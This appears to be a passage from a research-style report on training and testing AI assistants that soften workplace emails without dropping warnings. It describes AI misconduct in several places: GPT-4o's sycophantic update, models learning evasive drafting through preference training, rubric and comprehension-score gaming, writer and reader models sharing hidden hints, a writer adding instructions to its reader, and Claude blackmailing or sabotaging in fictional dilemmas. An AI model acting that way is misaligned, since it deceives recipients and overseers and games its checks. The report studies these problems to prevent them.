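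Żatuchin found little sign that models favour their own writing in particular. They chose their own text only 1.9 points more often than the general pattern predicted, which could be chance. The data could have reliably detected a preference of about 3.4 points, so a smaller one might exist. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges against human ratings, did find that most judges favoured text from the same model or a related one, in one case by 5.2 points. Using a judge from another company is therefore sensible, but it probably won't remove the larger preference that models share.

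For workplace email, this preference could penalise a sender who writes plainly. An engineer's clumsy but complete warning to Ruth might score lower than a polished draft that leaves out the deadline. The preference might also explain some of the models' advantage in the HR Simulator, though Nguyen and colleagues' experiments can't show how much.

The order of the texts also affects which one a judge prefers. In the runs where Żatuchin could check this, judges chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the judge and the material. A tester should show each pair of drafts in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the judge's preferred draft changes.

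### Readers from different cultures

A scale for respect that suits one office may be wrong for another. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) coded business messages translated between English and Japanese for formality, directness and softening language. A scholar of cross-cultural communication worked with a native Japanese speaker, because insiders and outsiders notice different things. For example, an outsider might dismiss as padding a stock Japanese opening whose absence an insider would notice.

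The design of *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) would also suit a test of drafts. The study used emails in which learners of Japanese asked for a recommendation letter or a deadline extension, or declined a request, along with native writers' versions of the same emails. Each human rater read one email and knew nothing about its writer. Models then rated both versions of 145 of the emails on the same nine statements. Because only the phrasing differs within each pair, a tester could use similar pairs to see whether a judge marks down an unfamiliar style.

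A tester could have native writers put the same difficult message into the form their own workplace would expect, keeping the core content fixed, and then ask colleagues there what they understood. Ratings of respect may differ a great deal between countries. The questions about core content need less adjustment, because a tester in any office can check whether Tom knows what he must deliver by the 14th.

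## How to train a model to keep the point while softening the tone

A developer who can measure evasion can train a model to avoid it. Ordinary preference training may make evasion worse, because the recipient never rates the draft.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Suppose a manager who dreads writing to Tom sees two drafts, only one of which warns Tom that his job is at risk. The manager picks the draft without the warning because it is a relief to read.

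Developers often turn such choices into scores. In a common formula, the chance that a rater prefers draft y₁ to draft y₂ depends on the gap between their scores, r:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁)))

If managers pick the evasive draft 60% of the time, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then makes high-scoring drafts more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In theory, the trained model writes draft y with probability

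π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability of writing it and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the evasive draft becomes about 58 times as likely relative to the clear one. A model that used to write each of them half the time would now write the evasive one 98% of the time.

Real training doesn't reach this ideal and also uses other signals. But the calculation shows how an assistant could evade almost every time even though 40% of managers preferred the clear draft.

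### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is a documented case of user approval helping to make a model sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined thumbs-up and thumbs-down data with other changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

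OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, so it sided with the users and released the model. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

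OpenAI then promised to let problems with deception or personality block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had earlier promised to change its core training techniques and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Its later Model Spec Evals fit the promise of better testing, but they don't show that it kept the others.

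The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but this written rule hadn't prevented the problem. *SpecEval* also found that newer versions of several large models followed their developers' rules less closely than older versions did. For example, GPT-4.1 did worse than GPT-4o on OpenAI's rules.

None of the promised changes would involve the recipient of an email. Sycophancy tests usually examine what a model tells its user, so an assistant could pass by telling the manager frankly that the plan is poor and still write Tom an email that hides the risk to his job.

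### What shifts a model's balance

Murthy and colleagues studied what makes a language model favor informing people or pleasing them. They gave language models the scenarios from Yoon's study, such as someone asking how their cake tasted, and fitted the polite-speech model to the language models' choices among the eight phrases. The fit estimates φ, the mix of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project, where 1 means only honesty.

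#### Prompts and reasoning

Prompts had large effects on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. When told to be informative rather than make someone feel good, the models put more weight on informing and φ rose sharply. Telling them to make someone feel good rather than be informative lowered both. Asking for both goals produced a more balanced φ. The models shifted much more than people with the same goals.

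A user who asks an assistant to "make this nicer" states only one of the two goals. A developer could add the other to the system prompt, for instance by telling the assistant to keep every fact and consequence in a message while softening it. This would take almost no effort to try, though an effect on verdicts about cakes may not carry over to emails.

With no goal in the prompt, φ was 0.23 higher in models that reasoned before answering with a small budget than in models that didn't reason, and 0.21 higher with a medium budget. The difference between the two budgets wasn't significant. Some of the increase may not be due to reasoning, because the comparison was partly between different models, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini.

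Reasoning didn't help when the prompt asked the model to make someone feel good. With reasoning, all three companies' models gave more weight to looking kind and little to informing the listener or actually pleasing them, a pattern Murthy and colleagues regard as a sign of sycophancy. The sharpest change came between no reasoning and a little. So a manager who asks only for a kinder tone can't count on a reasoning model to keep the warning. The researchers haven't yet checked for this pattern in models deliberately trained to be sycophantic, which would be a better test of whether it indicates sycophancy.

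#### Eight training configurations

To study training itself, the researchers used every combination of two starting models, two sets of feedback and two methods:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Feedback data | UltraFeedback, synthetic ratings that stress truthfulness and following instructions, or Anthropic's HH-RLHF, human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness |
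| Method | DPO, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse responses, or PPO, which has the model write responses and a reward model score them |

When eight models were tested at regular intervals, the largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. A developer who tests only the finished model could therefore miss when it started to favour pleasing people.

Both starting models ended up with more weight on informing after training on UltraFeedback, and more on pleasing after training on HH-RLHF. But Qwen kept a higher weight on informing than Llama whichever feedback data and training method the researchers used. They conclude that the starting model and its pretraining data may matter more than the feedback or the method.

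That conclusion needs some caution. The study compared only two starting models, and their developers had already tuned both to follow instructions, so the lasting differences may come partly from that tuning. The researchers also trained each model on the preferred responses before the main stage, which then made only one pass through the data. The reward model used for PPO had learned from parts of both feedback sets, which would make the configurations look more alike. Longer training on better data might change a model more.

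Murthy and colleagues cite work by Christian and others that traced biases in reward models to the pretrained models they were built on. If the same is true of reward models that score drafts, a developer may need to check them as carefully as the model that writes the drafts.

#### What eight phrases can't show

Multiple-choice scenarios make the measurement possible because the polite-speech model requires a fixed list of things the speaker could have said. But they leave out most of what makes an email difficult. Feedback on a cake involves no deadline and puts nobody's job at risk. A model choosing between "bad" and "not good" also can't add a reason, offer help, or leave out a date.

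The short format also forces a conflict between honesty and kindness that a longer message can often avoid, so a model's weight on informing may not predict whether it writes a clear email.

The researchers tried to move to free writing but ran into technical problems, such as smaller models being unable to produce a set of alternatives ranging from terrible to excellent. The estimated weights also fit imperfectly, with an average squared error of 0.03 on held-out data, compared with 0.06 for random weights. They are better suited to comparing models than to predicting what a particular model will write to Tom.

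### Two ways to reward a draft

A developer who can score drafts for clarity and kindness still has to turn those scores into a reward. Suppose both run from 0 to 1. Clarity, C, is how much of the core content a reader recovers, and kindness, K, is how considerate the message seems to someone who knows nothing else about the situation.

The simplest reward is a weighted sum:

R = (1 − λ) · C + λ · K

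where λ is the weight on kindness. The alternative is to maximise kindness subject to a minimum of clarity:

maximise K, subject to C ≥ c

In this invented example, draft A is clear but a little stiff, and draft B is warm but evasive. The weight on kindness is 0.6 and the minimum clarity is 0.8.

| Draft | Clarity | Kindness | Weighted sum | With the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66 | Allowed, scores 0.5 |
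| B | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.72 | Excluded |

The evasive draft wins under the weighted sum, but the minimum rules it out. Lowering the weight on kindness below about 0.55 would make A win but wouldn't remove the problem. Even at equal weights, a new draft with clarity 0.5 and kindness 1.0 would score 0.75 and beat A's 0.70.

Both designs would favor a draft that scores 0.85 for clarity and 0.8 for kindness. The choice between them therefore matters most when the model can't yet write such a draft, or when the news is so bad that no clear version will seem very kind.

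A developer could also improve the weighted sum by asking readers to rate kindness after they learn the facts. If draft B's kindness rating then fell from 1.0 to 0.3, its total would drop to 0.30. This takes more work, because each reader has to rate the draft twice or read an explanation.

#### Setting and enforcing the minimum

A minimum clarity score of 0.8 may be too lenient. If clarity is the share of readers who notice the warning, one in five could miss it. If it is the share of core points that a reader recovers, a draft could include four out of five and leave out the risk to Tom's job. It would be safer to set a separate minimum for each point, with the highest for points where a mistake would harm the recipient most. Training will tend to push clarity down towards the minimum, because a draft gets no extra reward for exceeding it.

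Enforcing the minimum also takes some care. A model that gets no reward for any failing draft learns little at the start, when most drafts may fail. A penalty that grows with the shortfall gives it more to learn from:

R = K − μ · max(0, c − C)

A has no shortfall and scores 0.5. B falls short by 0.5 and scores 1.0 − 0.5μ, so A scores higher only if μ is above 1. The developer can raise μ during training until drafts stop falling short. The check has to apply to each draft, because an average can hide failures. If half the drafts had clarity 1.0 and half had 0.6, the average would be exactly 0.8, but every recipient in the second group would get an unclear message.

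Murthy and colleagues mention multi-objective and constraint-based training as possible ways to keep a model's values stable while it learns other tasks, but they didn't test either.

### Where the training signal could come from

Any clarity score will contain errors, and training tends to reinforce drafts that score too high. Suppose a draft's true clarity is 0.7 and the scoring errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The draft has about a 16% chance of passing a minimum of 0.8. If the model writes ten such drafts and the errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one passes, and training then reinforces whatever made it pass. The four sources of data below have different weaknesses, so a developer would benefit from combining them.

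#### What recipients understood

The most direct source of training data is readers' answers to the open questions a tester would ask about a draft. Those answers could train a reward model to predict what readers will understand, since nobody can question people about every draft.

An assistant could game the comprehension score by being needlessly blunt. An email with "You could lose your job" in the subject line, the opening and the closing would score perfectly. So would an email telling Tom that his dismissal was certain, because a flat threat is harder to miss than an accurate "could". The reward should therefore penalise overstating the severity as well as understating it, and should still score respect. The training data should also include minor problems, such as a typo on a slide, where the message shouldn't leave the reader worried.

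#### Paired drafts

The model can be trained on pairs of emails that differ in only one respect. In one pair, both emails might give the same warning, one harshly and one considerately, with the considerate version marked as better. In another, both might be equally warm, but only one includes the warning, and that version is marked as better. Together, these pairs would teach the model to soften the tone without dropping the warning.

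The model could learn a shortcut. If the better email in each training pair is always longer, the model may just write longer emails. If every good example mentions dismissal, it may start threatening people whose jobs are safe. The developer needs some pairs in which the shorter email is better, and others in which the manager has nothing serious to say and the better email doesn't invent a threat.

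#### Rubric rewards

A developer could write a rubric for each request that gives points for including the facts, the consequence, the action and the deadline. This is cheaper than asking readers, and the developer can see why a draft lost points.

A model could satisfy the wording of a rubric without informing the reader. For example, it could write "There's always a theoretical chance this could affect your job, but let's not dwell on that!", which mentions the risk but dismisses it. It could also hide the warning in a postscript, or write a cold list of accusations that earns every point for content. As in testing, the criteria should describe what the reader can learn from the message, with a separate score for respect. The developer can also reserve some rubrics for testing only.

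#### Simulated recipients

A language model playing Tom, much as GPT-4o plays the characters in the HR Simulator, would allow far more tests than human readers could manage.

But the simulated Tom may read too well. A capable model might detect a warning in "this may come up in future planning conversations" that a tired engineer would miss. If the developer keeps training the reader alongside the writer, the two could develop hints that people would miss. The reader in Chen and Chen's study became better at detecting anger in polished comments after retraining on them, which helps with decoding but makes a model less like an ordinary colleague. Training with a simulated recipient that misses everything would instead push the writer to become increasingly blunt.

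The developer can reduce both risks by using several readers that don't change during training and regularly comparing their answers with people's answers. The readers should also ignore any instructions in the email, or the writer might learn to add a line telling them how to answer.

#### The sender's side

Developers should score the assistant's reply to the manager as well as the draft. A model trained only to inform Tom might restore a warning that the manager had decided to give him in person, without telling the manager. To discourage this, the simulated sender could report what they think the draft says, and the reward could fall if they are wrong. Developers should also check that the model doesn't learn to lecture the manager to look conscientious.

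### Teaching the reasons

Even a good reward may teach only a narrow habit, such as always mentioning jobs in emails about deadlines. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model learns more from explanations than from examples of good behaviour alone. Its tests put Claude in fictional dilemmas with incentives to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

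Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing examples by their scores from the preference model that Anthropic used in training worked even worse, probably because those scores were a poor guide to the right behaviour in such situations. A general preference score may be just as unreliable for choosing examples of drafting.

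Training on examples in which the assistant explained its ethical reasoning worked much better. The explanations were in the visible answer, not in hidden reasoning. The best set of these examples reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind reduced it to about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues got a similar result from a dataset 28 times smaller, in which users asked for advice about their own dilemmas. Each user had a reasonable goal but could reach it by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. Claude wrote each answer, then reread and rewrote it using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that rewrite, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time.

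A manager who wants to keep Tom and is tempted to hide the warning faces a dilemma similar to those in the advice data. A developer could add such requests to the training data, with replies that briefly explain why Tom needs to know about the risk and then provide a kind, clear draft. But Kutasov and colleagues measured the model's own misconduct, not the quality of its advice, and didn't test workplace drafting. Training on long ethical explanations could also make an assistant preachier when the manager only wants an email.

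### Whether the lesson carries over

Training on cases close to the test can make a model seem better than it is. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training improved results on the fictional dilemmas but not on separate audits of the model's behaviour. An assistant trained on a thousand messages about missed deadlines might write a perfect message to Tom and still leave the lost invoices out of an apology.

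Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is more pessimistic about such training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update describes a team's priorities and doesn't test workplace drafting either, but it deserves some weight because Anthropic makes Claude and has reason to want the training to work.

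*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports more encouraging results. The team mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into a model's normal training. The model did better on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and sycophancy, than one that had the same amount of training without this addition. Training on health conversations alone also improved behaviour in other fields. The model became harder to push towards harmful behaviour but still followed helpful instructions, which matters because an assistant must still accept reasonable requests for a softer tone.

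The evidence is mixed on training models with documents about good behaviour instead of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour, and that the gains survived later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which set of rules the earlier documents had discussed. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that such effects tended to disappear after reasoning training and didn't carry over to more realistic tests of chats and agents. The companies used different models, documents and later training, any of which could explain the disagreement.

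A developer can test whether a model's drafting generalises by keeping one kind of message out of training. They could train it on critical feedback and apologies, then test it on an engineer's warning to a director about a failed restore test. The test should also include a one-click "make it friendlier" button, which gives the assistant no room to explain itself, and messages in languages the training data didn't cover. If the model's versions keep the failed restore test, the requested decision and the deadline, it has probably learned something more general than how to write the kinds of messages it was trained on.
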